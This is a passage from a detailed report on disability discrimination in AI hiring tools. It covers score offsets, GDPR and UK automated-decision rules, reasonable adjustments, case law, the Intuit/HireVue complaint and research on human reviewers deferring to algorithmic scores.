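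The ACLU (2026) argues that Emotify closely resembles the tests clinicians use to diagnose autism and related conditions, and may therefore screen out qualified autistic applicants. It also argues that the test is probably a disability-related question or a medical examination, which California's employment law, like the Americans with Disabilities Act, prohibits before a conditional job offer. These are allegations, and the California Civil Rights Department's *Complaint Process* page explains that filing a complaint does not mean the department has found reasonable cause to believe anyone broke the law.

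Criteria does not appear to have replied publicly to the complaint, but on its earlier *Emotify* page it describes the test as job-relevant and extensively validated, and recommends it for jobs such as management, sales and customer service. When announcing its work with Specialisterne, a non-profit that promotes the employment of neurodivergent people, Criteria (2021) argued that tests of job-related cognitive abilities can identify talent that employers would otherwise overlook. This argument is reasonable for problem-solving tests, since an autistic applicant may do better on them than in a conventional interview, but it is much less convincing for a test of reading faces.

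Criteria's published evidence addresses the first of the three questions best. More than 3,000 people took two parts of Emotify and an established test of emotional understanding, and their scores correlated at 0.57, which suggests that the tests measure something similar. The evidence that the trait matters at work is weaker. Among 931 people, Emotify scores correlated at −0.19 with reporting a lot of conflict at work and at −0.12 with finding stressful events hard to get through. Scores account for less than 4% of the variation in reported conflict, and both outcomes are self-reported. Modest correlations can still be useful to an employer choosing among thousands of applicants, and Criteria notes that people with below-average scores were twice as likely to report conflict. The brief also refers to wider research linking this kind of emotional intelligence to job performance.

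The brief contains no evidence on whether the test works for each disability group. It describes the comparison group by sex, age and ethnicity, and gives no separate results for autistic people. An autistic manager might understand colleagues' feelings well from what they say, or by asking them, and still be slow to label an actor's expression. To find out whether the test works for autistic people, Criteria would need to compare test scores with colleagues' ratings of autistic and non-autistic employees.

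The usual corrections don't settle this dispute. Criteria's *Guide to Accommodating Accessibility Requirements* covers time adjustments, and its *Disability Accommodations* page tells candidates who need an accommodation to contact the employer. Allowing more than three seconds per face might help someone who recognises expressions slowly, but applicants have to ask for the extra time, which may mean disclosing autism before an offer. A more accurate test of how people read faces could strengthen the legal objection, because it might reveal more about who is autistic. An employer hiring software testers can avoid the problem by leaving the test out. An employer hiring counsellors has a better reason to assess how applicants respond to emotion, and could do so with a realistic conversation in which words and tone of voice count as well as faces.

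## Using a person's disability as an input to the decision

Even with better speech recognition, some applicants' transcripts are still too poor to score, and no vendor can correct every feature for every impairment. The employer could instead tell the system which applicants have a speech impairment and have it apply a different rule to them. Equality law and data protection law conflict most directly over this use of disability data in the decision itself.

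### Four methods

The employer could set a separate pass mark for each group, for example 53 for applicants with a speech impairment and 65 for everyone else. Or it could keep 65 as the pass mark for everyone and add an offset of 12 points to the scores of applicants with a speech impairment. Both methods pass the same people, because 53 plus 12 is 65. With the offset, however, a recruiter may see a score of 68 and never learn that the software gave the recording 56.

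A third option is to make disability a feature and let the training process work out how much it should count. A logistic regression might look like this:

log(odds of being hired) = a + b × content + c × pauses + d × disability + e × disability × pauses

Disability is 1 for applicants with a speech impairment and 0 for everyone else. The weight d is a learned offset. The last term lets pauses count differently for the two groups: their weight is c + e for applicants with a speech impairment and c for everyone else. In the lending example, a model with dyslexia status as an input could learn that capital letters do not predict repayment for borrowers with dyslexia. It would then estimate their chance of repaying at the correct 93% instead of 87%.

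A learned offset can also penalise disabled applicants instead of helping them. In the vendor's records of 10,000 past applicants, recruiters hired 10% of disabled applicants and 20% of the others. If no other feature explained the difference, a model trained on those decisions would give disability a weight of −0.81, which cuts a disabled applicant's predicted odds of being hired by more than half. In Britain that would be direct discrimination. The vendor should learn the weight from more reliable labels, such as an expert panel's judgements, and check that it does not lower disabled applicants' scores.

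The fourth method is routing, which sends people to a model built for their group. Binns and Kirkham cite a proposal by Trewin and colleagues for a speech recogniser tuned to people who stutter or slur their words. Routing corrects the transcript rather than the final score, so applicants get credit for what they said. It works only if the vendor has enough recordings to build the second model. Trewin and colleagues warn of an "ethical minefield" if the system guesses who is disabled and routes people on that basis. The vendor can avoid guessing, or asking applicants to disclose a disability, by running every recording through both recognisers and letting each applicant choose the better transcript.

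### Accuracy and rankings

Binns and Kirkham, drawing on Lipton and colleagues, list three advantages of these methods over retraining without the disability input. The methods lose less accuracy for a given reduction in the gap between groups, keep people in the same order within each group, and do not create new disparities inside a group.

The accuracy argument follows from simple arithmetic. If an applicant has a probability p of being suitable, passing that person instead of rejecting them changes the expected number of correct decisions by

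p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Passing someone with a p of 0.45 lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.1, while passing someone with a p of 0.30 lowers it by 0.4. An employer that wants to pass more people from one group should therefore start with those just below the pass mark, which is what lowering the mark for that group does. A model retrained without disability as an input may instead pass someone with a p of 0.30 who pauses a lot and reject someone with a p of 0.45 who doesn't.

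An offset can raise accuracy if the original scores understate a group's ability. In the first recruitment round, 7 of the 20 suitable applicants with a speech impairment passed, as did 1 of the 20 unsuitable ones. Suppose that adding 12 points to this group's scores raises those figures to 14 and 2, giving recruiters eight more people to interview. The system then makes 32 correct decisions about these 40 people, up from 26, and its true and false positive rates for them match the 70% and 10% for everyone else.

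The argument about rankings is weaker for disability than for sex. It depends on the score ranking people correctly within the group, so that the only error is in how it scores the group as a whole. Years of experience may measure the same thing for all women, but a fluency score falls further for a severe stammer than for a mild one. If the software ranks one applicant who stammers below another because their stammer is more severe, keeping the order within the group leaves that error uncorrected.

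### What 12 points do for three applicants

Suppose the vendor chose 12 points by comparing fluency scores in its paid panel. Members who stammer averaged 40 for fluency and the others averaged 70. Content counts for 60% of the interview score and fluency for 40%, so a stammer cost 0.4 × 30 = 12 points on average. Three applicants now disclose a stammer:

| Stammer | Content | Fluency | Original score | With 12 points | If fluency were 70 |
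| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 60 | 60 | 60, fails | 72, passes | 64, fails |
| Moderate | 80 | 20 | 56, fails | 68, passes | 76, passes |
| Severe | 80 | 5 | 50, fails | 62, fails | 76, passes |

The offset raises the second applicant's score from 56 to 68, so this applicant gets an interview for a good answer. But the mild stammer lowered the first applicant's score by only 4 points, so the offset gives that applicant 8 points too many. The severe stammer lowered the third applicant's score by 26 points, so the offset gives 14 too few, and the third applicant fails with an answer as good as the second's. The first applicant now has the highest score despite giving the weakest answer. The last column is only an estimate, and it may be too low for the third applicant because the content score comes from a transcript that could be full of errors.

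Separate offsets for mild, moderate and severe stammers would fit better, but applicants would have to disclose how severe their stammer is, and the vendor would have to estimate each offset from a fraction of its panel. A fixed offset also gives people a reason to claim a stammer they do not have. If an employer responds by asking for medical evidence, it collects far more sensitive data than the offset requires.

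If the job does not require fluency, removing it from the score means all three people are judged on their answers, and no one has to disclose a disability. An offset makes more sense as a temporary measure for a fault the vendor has measured but not yet repaired.

### Equality law for disability, sex and race

UK law allows disabled people to be treated more favourably, and Binns and Kirkham give the example of weighting or discounting the score of someone with a speech impairment. Adding a fixed number of points to women's scores would normally give rejected men a claim. Section 159 of the Equality Act lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or underrepresented group, but only over someone equally qualified, and not as part of a policy of favouring that group in recruitment. A fixed offset is such a policy, and it can place a woman above a man who scored higher.

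Members of the British government's Disability Confident scheme already apply something like a lower pass mark by hand. The scheme asks them to offer an interview to disabled applicants who meet the minimum criteria for a job, even if other applicants are stronger.

The main risk under UK equality law is still a claim from a disabled person whom the offset leaves out, such as a blind applicant. Direct discrimination requires a comparison between people in materially similar circumstances, so the employer's best answer is that the software misread one applicant's speech but not the other's. The employer needs test results to support that answer.

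In the EU, Article 7 of the employment directive leaves positive measures for disabled people to national law, and some countries go well beyond an offset. German law, for instance, requires public employers to interview severely disabled applicants unless they clearly lack the necessary qualifications. An employer can also defend an individual correction as reasonable accommodation if the person needs it to compete fairly.

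The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter about preferences based on sex. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the underrepresented sex ahead of better-qualified rivals. Adding points to every woman's hiring score would face the same objection.

The contrast between disability and other protected characteristics is sharpest in American law. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different pass marks because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The first two methods do almost exactly this, but the ban does not cover disability, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) does not let applicants claim discrimination because they are not disabled.

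If a disability impairs someone's "sensory, manual, or speaking skills", the ADA requires employment tests to measure the skills they are meant to measure and not the impairment, unless the impaired skill is what the test is meant to measure. Better transcription meets that requirement more directly than a flat 12-point offset, but an offset may be defensible if the employer has evidence for its size. Before making a job offer, the employer can act only on disability information that applicants volunteer, for example when it describes the interview and asks whether they need an accommodation.

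### Article 22 of the GDPR

An employer in the EU must also comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The video interview produces such decisions, because nobody at the employer reviews applicants who score below 65.

The employer must meet two tests. The first, in Article 22(2), requires the decision to be necessary for a contract with the applicant, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. European regulators have accepted that automated shortlisting may be necessary for a contract when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but this is harder to argue with 1,000 applicants.

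Article 22(4) adds the second test when a decision uses special category data. The employer must have suitable safeguards and rely on one of two Article 9 exceptions, explicit consent or substantial public interest. Article 22(4) leaves out the exception for duties under employment law, which is the natural one for a reasonable adjustment. A recruiter can rely on that exception to make allowance for an applicant's stammer, but an employer cannot rely on it when software makes the same allowance without human involvement.

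Binns and Kirkham point out that the restriction applies even when the input helps the applicant. Someone who passes only because of the 12 points has still been subject to an automated decision that used their health data.

### Articles 22A to 22D in the UK

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

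An employer that uses no special category data can now make solely automated decisions without fitting them into one of the three old categories. It needs an ordinary lawful basis, such as its legitimate interests, but cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a separate basis that covers a list of purposes approved in advance. Article 22C requires the employer to tell applicants about the decision and to let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

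Article 22B keeps the old restriction for any significant decision based "entirely or partly" on special category data. Such a decision is allowed with explicit consent. Otherwise, it must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and the substantial public interest exception must also apply. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), applies the restriction even when a decision uses only a small amount of such data.

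The rules are awkward for disabled applicants. An employer's software that penalises pauses falls under the more relaxed rules if it has no disability input and is not designed to infer health, but the strict rules apply if the employer adds a disability input to correct the penalty.

The ICO treats inferred health information as special category data, however uncertain the inference, if the organisation means to make it or to treat someone differently because of it. This is stricter than the ICO's general guidance, which also considers how certain the inference is. Routing applicants to another speech recogniser because they probably stammer would therefore fall under the rules for special category data.

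The employer also cannot argue that the 12 points are just a fixed rule. The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) accepts that a system may apply a simple human rule without making a decision itself, as when a shop's software rejects a type of payment card. But the interview score evaluates a person, and the draft gives recruitment without meaningful human involvement as an example of a significant effect. The manager's choice of 12 does not count as human involvement, because designing a system happens long before anyone decides about a particular applicant.

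All of this guidance is provisional. The consultation ended on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the new one is final. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator was still gathering evidence in October for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on the subject as forthcoming. Article 22B is already law, so employers need not wait for the final guidance to know that a disability input triggers the restriction.

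### When both choices may be unlawful

The equality monitoring condition, one of the public interest grounds in UK law, does not cover decisions about a particular person, such as adding 12 points to one applicant's score. This is true even if the rule is written for a whole group, because the system must still look up each applicant's answer about disability to apply it.

Binns and Kirkham find that equality law and data protection law can conflict here. A system that doesn't use disability as an input may indirectly discriminate against people with speech impairments, but the employer may have no lawful way to process that data. If the system can't be made fair without the input, the two bodies of law together could make it unlawful to use.

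They see some merit in that outcome, because a technical correction can give a false sense of having fixed a deeper problem, and the legal obstacle may push an organisation to reconsider the whole system. They also regret that the obstacle could block a carefully adjusted system that disabled people would welcome. Both points are reasonable, but the first matters more for the video interview, because the flat offset in the table failed the applicant with the most severe impairment.

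The two laws conflict only when the decision is significant, no person is meaningfully involved, and no adequate correction works without the disability input. An employer that could have removed the fluency score did not have to choose between them. It would also struggle to defend an indirect discrimination claim by saying that data protection law prevented the 12-point correction, because that law still allowed it to have a person watch the recording.

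### Explicit consent

The employer could ask each applicant for permission to use their speech impairment in the decision. Consent is even less voluntary here than for monitoring, because an applicant who refuses keeps a score that the employer knows is too low.

The ICO expects the organisation to ask for explicit consent separately, name the type of data, and explain the logic of the decision and its likely consequences. Under Article 22B, the decision must rest entirely on data whose use the person has explicitly agreed to. The organisation therefore needs the applicant's explicit consent both to use the disability answer and to score the recording automatically.

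Consent becomes much more convincing if an applicant who refuses gets a fair assessment from a person instead. But an employer with a good human alternative has less need for the automated offset. Relying on consent works better where the organisation has little power over the person. For example, an online language school could let students choose between an examiner and software adapted to their speech, and award the same certificate either way.

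### Another public interest condition

UK law has 23 substantial public interest conditions, but few apply to employers. Binns and Kirkham identify one for not-for-profit bodies that support people with a particular disability. Unlike the equality monitoring condition, it can cover decisions about an individual. A stammering charity might rely on it to match its members automatically with mentors or training places, but a commercial employer could not because it is not a not-for-profit body.

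Public bodies may be able to rely on a separate condition, which covers processing that is necessary, for reasons of substantial public interest, to exercise a function that legislation gives the organisation. A council might argue that its statutory power to appoint staff, read with its equality duty, meets this test. The ICO takes a fairly broad view of when the law authorises an automated decision. The organisation needs a legal power and a reasonable, proportionate way of using it, but the legislation does not have to mention automation.

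The council would still have to show that an automated offset was necessary, which is difficult when a recruiter could review the few recordings concerned. A private employer has a weaker case, because the duty to make adjustments is an obligation and not obviously a "function" in this sense. It would be unwise to build a hiring system on the view that the duty counts as a function without a ruling to support it.

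In the EU, an employer that wants to use a person's disability as an input to the decision needs an EU or national law that authorises this, serves a substantial public interest and contains suitable safeguards. A national duty to interview disabled applicants nearly meets this requirement, but it might not authorise software to apply the duty without human involvement.

### Whether Article 4a of the AI Act helps

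An employer might argue that the 12 points are a form of bias correction, and that Article 4a therefore provides the substantial public interest that Article 22(4) of the GDPR requires. The employer could comply with the deletion rule by deleting each applicant's answer after the decision.

The argument has several weaknesses. Article 4a allows this use of disability data only exceptionally and where strictly necessary, whereas an offset would use the data in every recruitment round for as long as the system runs. The data must also be deleted once the bias is corrected, which suggests that correction means repairing the system so that it no longer needs the data. An offset leaves the fault in place and compensates for it one person at a time. The employer would also have to explain why removing a feature, retraining the model or using a recruiter would not work.

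Even if Article 4a did cover the offset, it would meet only the public interest requirement. The employer would still need to satisfy Article 22(2), and Article 4a neither establishes that an automated decision is necessary for a contract nor authorises one. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of the proposed GDPR changes, refers organisations that need sensitive data for bias correction to the AI Act, but it does so while explaining exceptions to Article 9, not Article 22. Until a court or regulator decides otherwise, the safer reading is that Article 4a covers testing and repairing the model but not a permanent disability input.

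### A person who takes the decision

The restrictions do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in making the decision. Under the ICO's draft, that person should understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated. The employer should also record what the reviewer did.

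In the UK, the employer can have a recruiter decide only the 40 cases in which it takes a speech impairment into account, and leave the other 960 automated under the lighter rules. Reviewing the 40 recordings takes ten hours at 15 minutes each. The recruiter can consider the disability under the employment law exception, and can see when 12 points are too many or too few for a particular applicant.

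The human involvement has to be meaningful, and a recruiter who sees only "68, pass" and clicks a button does not meet that requirement. Under Article 22A, it also matters how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. It would be better to show the recruiter the original score, the transcript and the recording, with the offset as a suggestion at most.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks used when deciding on loans. A poor score led to refusal almost every time. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, and the agency replied that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal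 counted as the decision, the lender would not have the information about the score and the agency would not have to provide it.

An EU employer therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by placing a recruiter after the software if recruiters nearly always follow the score. The vendor may itself have to comply with Article 22 if it decides how and why it produces the scores, as SCHUFA did. The court gave no percentage, but the employer can track how often recruiters reject the recommendation. If they reject only 1 in 400, the employer should examine the human stage. Accurate scores would also produce few disagreements, so the employer should check whether recruiters opened the recordings. British courts can consider the judgment but do not have to follow it.

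### Automating only the passes

The last option is to leave rejections, the decisions that cause the harm, to people. The software could pass everyone who scores 65 or more and send the rest to recruiters. In the first round, 608 of the 1,000 applicants failed, so at 15 minutes each the reviews would take 152 hours. A recruiter would review all three people in the table without anyone having to disclose a stammer, and the system would need no disability input. If 152 hours is too much, the employer could review only scores from 50 to 64, but the software would then still reject anyone whose impairment pushed their score below 50.

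This arrangement removes the conflict over the disability input and also helps people who would never have claimed the 12 points. An EU employer would still need to check whether the automatic passes satisfy Article 22(2), and recruiters may still undervalue people who stammer.

### Proposals to change Article 22

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), issued in November, would have changed Article 22 of the GDPR to let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. That would have helped an employer with 1,000 applicants to meet the first test. The proposal left the separate restriction on special category data in place, so it would not have made using disability as an input lawful.

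The change soon lost support among member states. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the change's apparent removal from a Council compromise text. White's account of the position the Council adopted in October covers personal data, AI training and cookies, but mentions no change to Article 22. The change could still return in negotiations with the European Parliament.

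The table below shows a private employer's legal position as of December 2026. The last row shows how the law would treat the same offset for sex or race.

| Method | UK | EU | US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra points or a lower pass mark, applied automatically | Equality law allows it against complaints from non-disabled people. Article 22B usually blocks it | Depends on national equality law. Article 22(4) usually blocks it | The ADA gives non-disabled people no claim. The employer cannot ask about disability before an offer |
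| Disability as a model feature | Same limits, and direct discrimination if the model learns a penalty | Same limits, and direct discrimination if the model learns a penalty | Same limit on questions, and a learned penalty would be discrimination |
| Routing by disability to another model | Equality law allows it. Article 22B probably applies if the final decision is automated | May be reasonable accommodation. Article 22(4) probably applies if the final decision is automated | Fits the duty to test skills and not impaired speech |
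| Extra points suggested to a recruiter who decides | Lawful if the recruiter's involvement is meaningful | May be reasonable accommodation. *SCHUFA* matters if the recruiter draws strongly on the score | Lawful if the applicant volunteers the information and the employer keeps it confidential |
| The same extra points for sex or race | Normally direct discrimination | Very likely unlawful for sex, and risky for race | Title VII forbids it |

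## Adjustments and human review for people the model does not fit

A model can treat a disability group as well as everyone else on average and still fail some of its members every time. Suppose the vendor has corrected the video interview, and 14 of the 20 suitable applicants with a speech impairment now pass, the same 70% rate as for other suitable applicants. All 14 are among the 15 with mild or moderate impairments. The other five have severe impairments, and the software still gets about half their words wrong. A fluent applicant who fails might do better with another recording, but these five would probably fail however often they applied and however good their answers were.

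A pass rate based on five people is unreliable, and someone with a rare impairment may be the only such applicant in years. For applicants in such small groups, the employer has to change the assessment itself or have a person make the decision.

### Why one person's disadvantage is enough

The clearest British case is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's judgment in *The Government Legal Service v Ms T Brookes* (2017). Terri Brookes, a law graduate with Asperger's syndrome, applied to be a government trainee solicitor. Several thousand people applied each year for about 35 places, and the first stage was an online multiple-choice test that a computer could mark. Brookes asked in advance to give short written answers instead. The employer said it had no alternative format but could allow extra time, although the test had no time limit. It guaranteed disabled applicants an interview only if they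 passed this test and two others. Brookes scored 12 out of 22, and the pass mark was 14.

The employer argued that some people with Asperger's do well on multiple-choice tests and that no other applicant with the condition had asked for a different format. The tribunal replied that the same disability can affect people differently, so it had to consider Brookes herself. She had difficulty reasoning about hypothetical situations, her university had made adjustments for her, and nobody offered another explanation for her score. The medical evidence was inconclusive, but the tribunal found that her condition was the likely reason she failed. The appeal judges added that she didn't have to prove this, only that the format made the test substantially harder for her to pass.

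The employer also argued that the test could not be separated from the skill it measured, effective decision-making. The tribunal accepted that trainees needed the skill but found that insisting on multiple choice was disproportionate. Brookes won £860 in compensation, and the tribunal recommended that the employer apologise and make its testing more flexible. The Equality Commission for Northern Ireland's *Recruiting disabled people* uses the case to advise employers to ask whether a test is the only efficient way of measuring something, and whether they could reasonably use an alternative.

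### When the duty applies in the UK

Under Schedule 8 to the Equality Act (*Limitations on the duty*), an employer has no duty to make reasonable adjustments if it doesn't know, and couldn't reasonably be expected to know, that a disabled person is applying. The same exception applies if the employer doesn't know, and couldn't reasonably be expected to know, about the disadvantage that person is likely to face.

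That second kind of ignorance can defeat a claim even when the employer knows about the disability. In *S Glasson v The Insolvency Service* (2024), an employee with a stammer told his employer before a promotion interview that he might need more time to answer. He also shortened his answers to avoid stammering, but did not mention this. Employment Cases Update's *Glasson v The Insolvency Service* (2024) reports that he finished one point behind the second of two successful candidates. The tribunal accepted that the shorter answers had affected his performance, but his claim about adjustments failed because the employer neither knew nor should have known that he was shortening them.

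An employer that receives an unclear request should still follow it up. Dr Mallon, who has dyspraxia, told the engineering company AECOM that he could not complete its online application form and offered to answer the questions by phone. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, a tribunal found that his condition made him too anxious to create the username and password he needed to open the form. The tribunal did not think he should have had to explain this by email. AECOM lost on three of its four grounds of appeal, according to Employment Cases Update's *Aecom Limited v Mallon* (2023), but the appeal judges sent one point back to be reconsidered. In July 2026, the tribunal decided in *Dr C Mallon v AECOM Limited* (2026) that he had not been a genuine applicant, dismissed his claim and set aside its earlier judgments. The case therefore no longer shows that AECOM broke the law, but phoning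 is still the obvious response when an applicant says an online form is the problem.

Service providers have to plan ahead. A bank that identifies callers by voice must consider people whose speech the software can't process before any of them complains. But a provider doesn't have to change the basic nature of its service. Binns and Kirkham infer that a company whose service is intrinsically based on AI probably doesn't have to offer an alternative without it. That exception would not cover the bank, because its service is providing accounts and it uses voice recognition only to identify callers.

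An employer that buys the test from a vendor still has its duty, because Schedule 8, under the heading *Work*, covers practices that someone else applies on the employer's behalf. The contract should therefore allow the employer to move an applicant out of the automated interview and set a deadline for the vendor to respond to a request for a change.

Whether an adjustment is reasonable depends mainly on how well it would work, how practical it is, and what the employer can afford. Binns and Kirkham note that courts have required some expensive adjustments, though not at unlimited cost, and that the employer may choose the method. An applicant who asks for a human interviewer may have to accept typed answers if these remove the disadvantage just as well. In the example, half-hour interviews for the five applicants with severe impairments would take two and a half hours in total, and most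 employers would find it hard to argue that this is unreasonable.

### Accommodation in the United States

Under long-standing guidance on the testing rules of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), an employer that can't offer a test in another format may have to assess the skill another way, such as through an interview or the person's work experience. An applicant who realizes only during the test that they need a change can still ask for one then.

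The employer and applicant are then expected to work out a solution together. An applicant who stops taking part may lose the Act's protection. Human Resources Director's *Appeals court sides with employer that rejected deaf ambulance driver* (2026) attributes the employer's victory to the applicant's failure to continue the discussion.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has withdrawn its guidance on AI and workplace discrimination, HR Dive reports, but the statute still applies. California regulations in force since October 2025 state that software measuring reaction time, dexterity, tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate against disabled people, and that employers may need to provide accommodations. Under these regulations, a game or puzzle that is likely to reveal a disability may count as a medical inquiry. The regulations can also cover vendors that act as an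 employer's agents.

A federal court ruling in San Francisco increased the legal risk for vendors in June 2026. Sellers reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026) that the judge refused to dismiss a claim that the software company Workday screens applicants using signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. The judge also held that California law could apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters. Workday denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided whether its software discriminates.

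### A procedure for requesting changes

Applicants can ask for the right change only if they know what the software does. A workable procedure for the video interview has six steps:

1. Tell applicants what the system measures and how, before they record anything. The employer might explain that software transcribes each answer and scores its content, that each answer has a two-minute limit, and that nobody scores facial expressions. An Illinois law on AI video interviews already requires employers to explain how the AI works and what kinds of characteristics it evaluates. New York City requires notice ten business days in advance, with instructions for requesting an alternative, though employers there don't have to agree to one under that law.
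2. Ask what would get in the applicant's way, without asking for a diagnosis. Options might include "software often misunderstands my speech", "I need to read the questions" and "I give shorter answers than I would like when speaking". The last would have alerted the employer in *Glasson*.
3. Decide quickly, for example within two working days, and pause the applicant's deadline until the change is ready.
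4. Provide an equivalent route, with the same questions, criteria and chance of reaching the next stage. If some applicants type their answers, the employer needs a panel to set a comparable standard, because a typed answer may look more polished than a spoken one.
5. Keep the request away from whoever scores the answers. A separate team can arrange the change and pass on only what an interviewer needs to know. The vendor should not store "used an accommodation" where a model could later use it as a feature.
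6. Check what happened to everyone who asked. Suppose 30 applicants request another route, 24 complete it and 12 pass. The pass rate is 50% among those who finished but 40% among those who asked, and the employer should find out why six gave up.

The employer can do the last step with totals for each route, without copying people's reasons into its fairness-testing database.

### Matching the change to the problem

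Extra time is a common adjustment and easy to program into a test. It solves only problems that are about time.

| Problem | Change that can solve it | Change that leaves it in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A deaf applicant can't hear the questions | Written questions, or captions that a person has checked | Automatic captions that get technical terms wrong |
| The software can't transcribe the applicant's speech | Typed answers or a human interviewer | More time, or captions on the questions |
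| The countdown ends while the applicant is stammering | No time limit, if the model ignores pauses | More time, if the model still counts pauses |
| The model misreads an applicant with facial paralysis | Scoring without the video, or a human interviewer | More time or a second attempt |
| An autistic applicant finds multiple-choice scenarios ambiguous | Short written answers | More time |
| An applicant with chronic fatigue can't finish in one sitting | Several short sessions | One longer session |

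A longer recording would not help the five applicants with severe speech impairments, because the software would get the extra words wrong too. Typed answers would solve the problem for some of them, but cerebral palsy can affect a person's hands as well as their speech, and written English may be a second language for a deaf person who signs. A human interviewer is the most adaptable choice because an interviewer can ask someone to repeat a word, though interviewers have prejudices too. The employer should ask applicants which change would work for them before choosing one.

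### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

An American case shows how one applicant can face two barriers and have neither resolved. In March 2025, the ACLU filed its *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) with Colorado's civil rights agency and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. It concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who worked several tax seasons for Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax. The complaint describes strong performance ratings, yearly bonuses and a promotion to a role supporting about 400 staff.

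According to the complaint, Intuit already had evidence that software misheard D.K. In her first year, a system that checked whether staff followed their scripts marked her down because it could not recognise her deaf accent. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chats. In 2023, she told the head of the company's accessibility team that HireVue's video interviews might exclude disabled people.

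D.K. applied for a manager's post the following spring, with her manager's encouragement, and Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview. The email included an address for technical support but no information about accommodations. She knew whom to ask and requested captions typed by a person. Intuit told her she could turn on subtitles in HireVue, but when she started the interview she found no such option. She relied on her web browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes with complicated words. Intuit rejected her in August 2024. The feedback she received the next month was to give more concise answers and practise active listening.

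Both companies told HR Dive that the complaint was entirely without merit. HireVue's chief executive said Intuit had not used a HireVue AI-based assessment, and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

If HireVue is right, the claim that software misheard and marked down D.K.'s answers has no basis. The complaint's evidence on this point is thin, because D.K. inferred from the return address and generic wording that software had written her feedback. The claim about captions does not depend on AI. The captions she requested would have helped her understand the questions but would not have prevented any errors in transcribing her answers. D.K. considered asking to skip the HireVue interview, which could have solved both problems, but feared this would hurt her chances.

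Public Justice, one of the organisations that brought the complaint, lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*. Neither agency appears to have announced a decision by December 2026.

### The right to have a person look again

Applicants who don't request an adjustment may not learn that the software misread them until the employer rejects them. In the UK, if the decision was solely automated, they can use Article 22C to contest it and have a person intervene. The employer has to provide that intervention, so referring the applicant to the vendor's help desk is not enough.

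The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which introduced Article 22C, sets no deadline for the review and does not require the employer to keep the job open. It lets the government add more detailed regulations. In the EU, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people similar rights when an automated decision rests on a contract or their consent. The AI Act will also entitle applicants to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them, once its high-risk rules apply. US federal law gives no general right to human review of a hiring decision, so disabled applicants there depend mainly on the ADA.

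These rights are useful only if the reviewer reconsiders the applicant. A reviewer who only checks that the software added up the score correctly will miss any errors in the transcript. For the video interview, the reviewer should watch the recording, read any explanation the applicant has sent and judge the answers against the job criteria before the employer fills the vacancy.

### Whether reviewers correct the software or follow it

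Experiments give good reason to doubt that adding a human reviewer is enough. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. Some participants were vulnerable to the AI's bias even when they thought its recommendations were poor.

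Better software may make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and gave some recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and judged them less accurately than those with the worse AI. This is worrying for disabled applicants, because a system that is right about nearly everyone gives recruiters little reason to look closely at the few people it assesses wrongly.

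Evidence from a real workplace is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who used a risk score to screen calls to an American child welfare hotline. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had other information about the family, which probably helped them notice that something was wrong.

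None of these studies tested decisions about disabled people, but together they suggest that reviewers need evidence that does not come from the model, and time to use it. A recruiter who sees a garbled transcript next to a score of 41 cannot use one to check the other, because both reflect the same error. The employer should have recruiters watch the recording and write down a provisional decision before they see the score.

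The employer can also test its recruiters. Suppose a panel has judged 20 volunteers' recordings suitable, including several by people with speech impairments. One group of recruiters sees the recordings without scores and passes 17. A similar group sees the same recordings with false scores of 40 and passes 9. The scores are clearly swaying the second group, so the employer can't rely on those recruiters to catch the model's mistakes.

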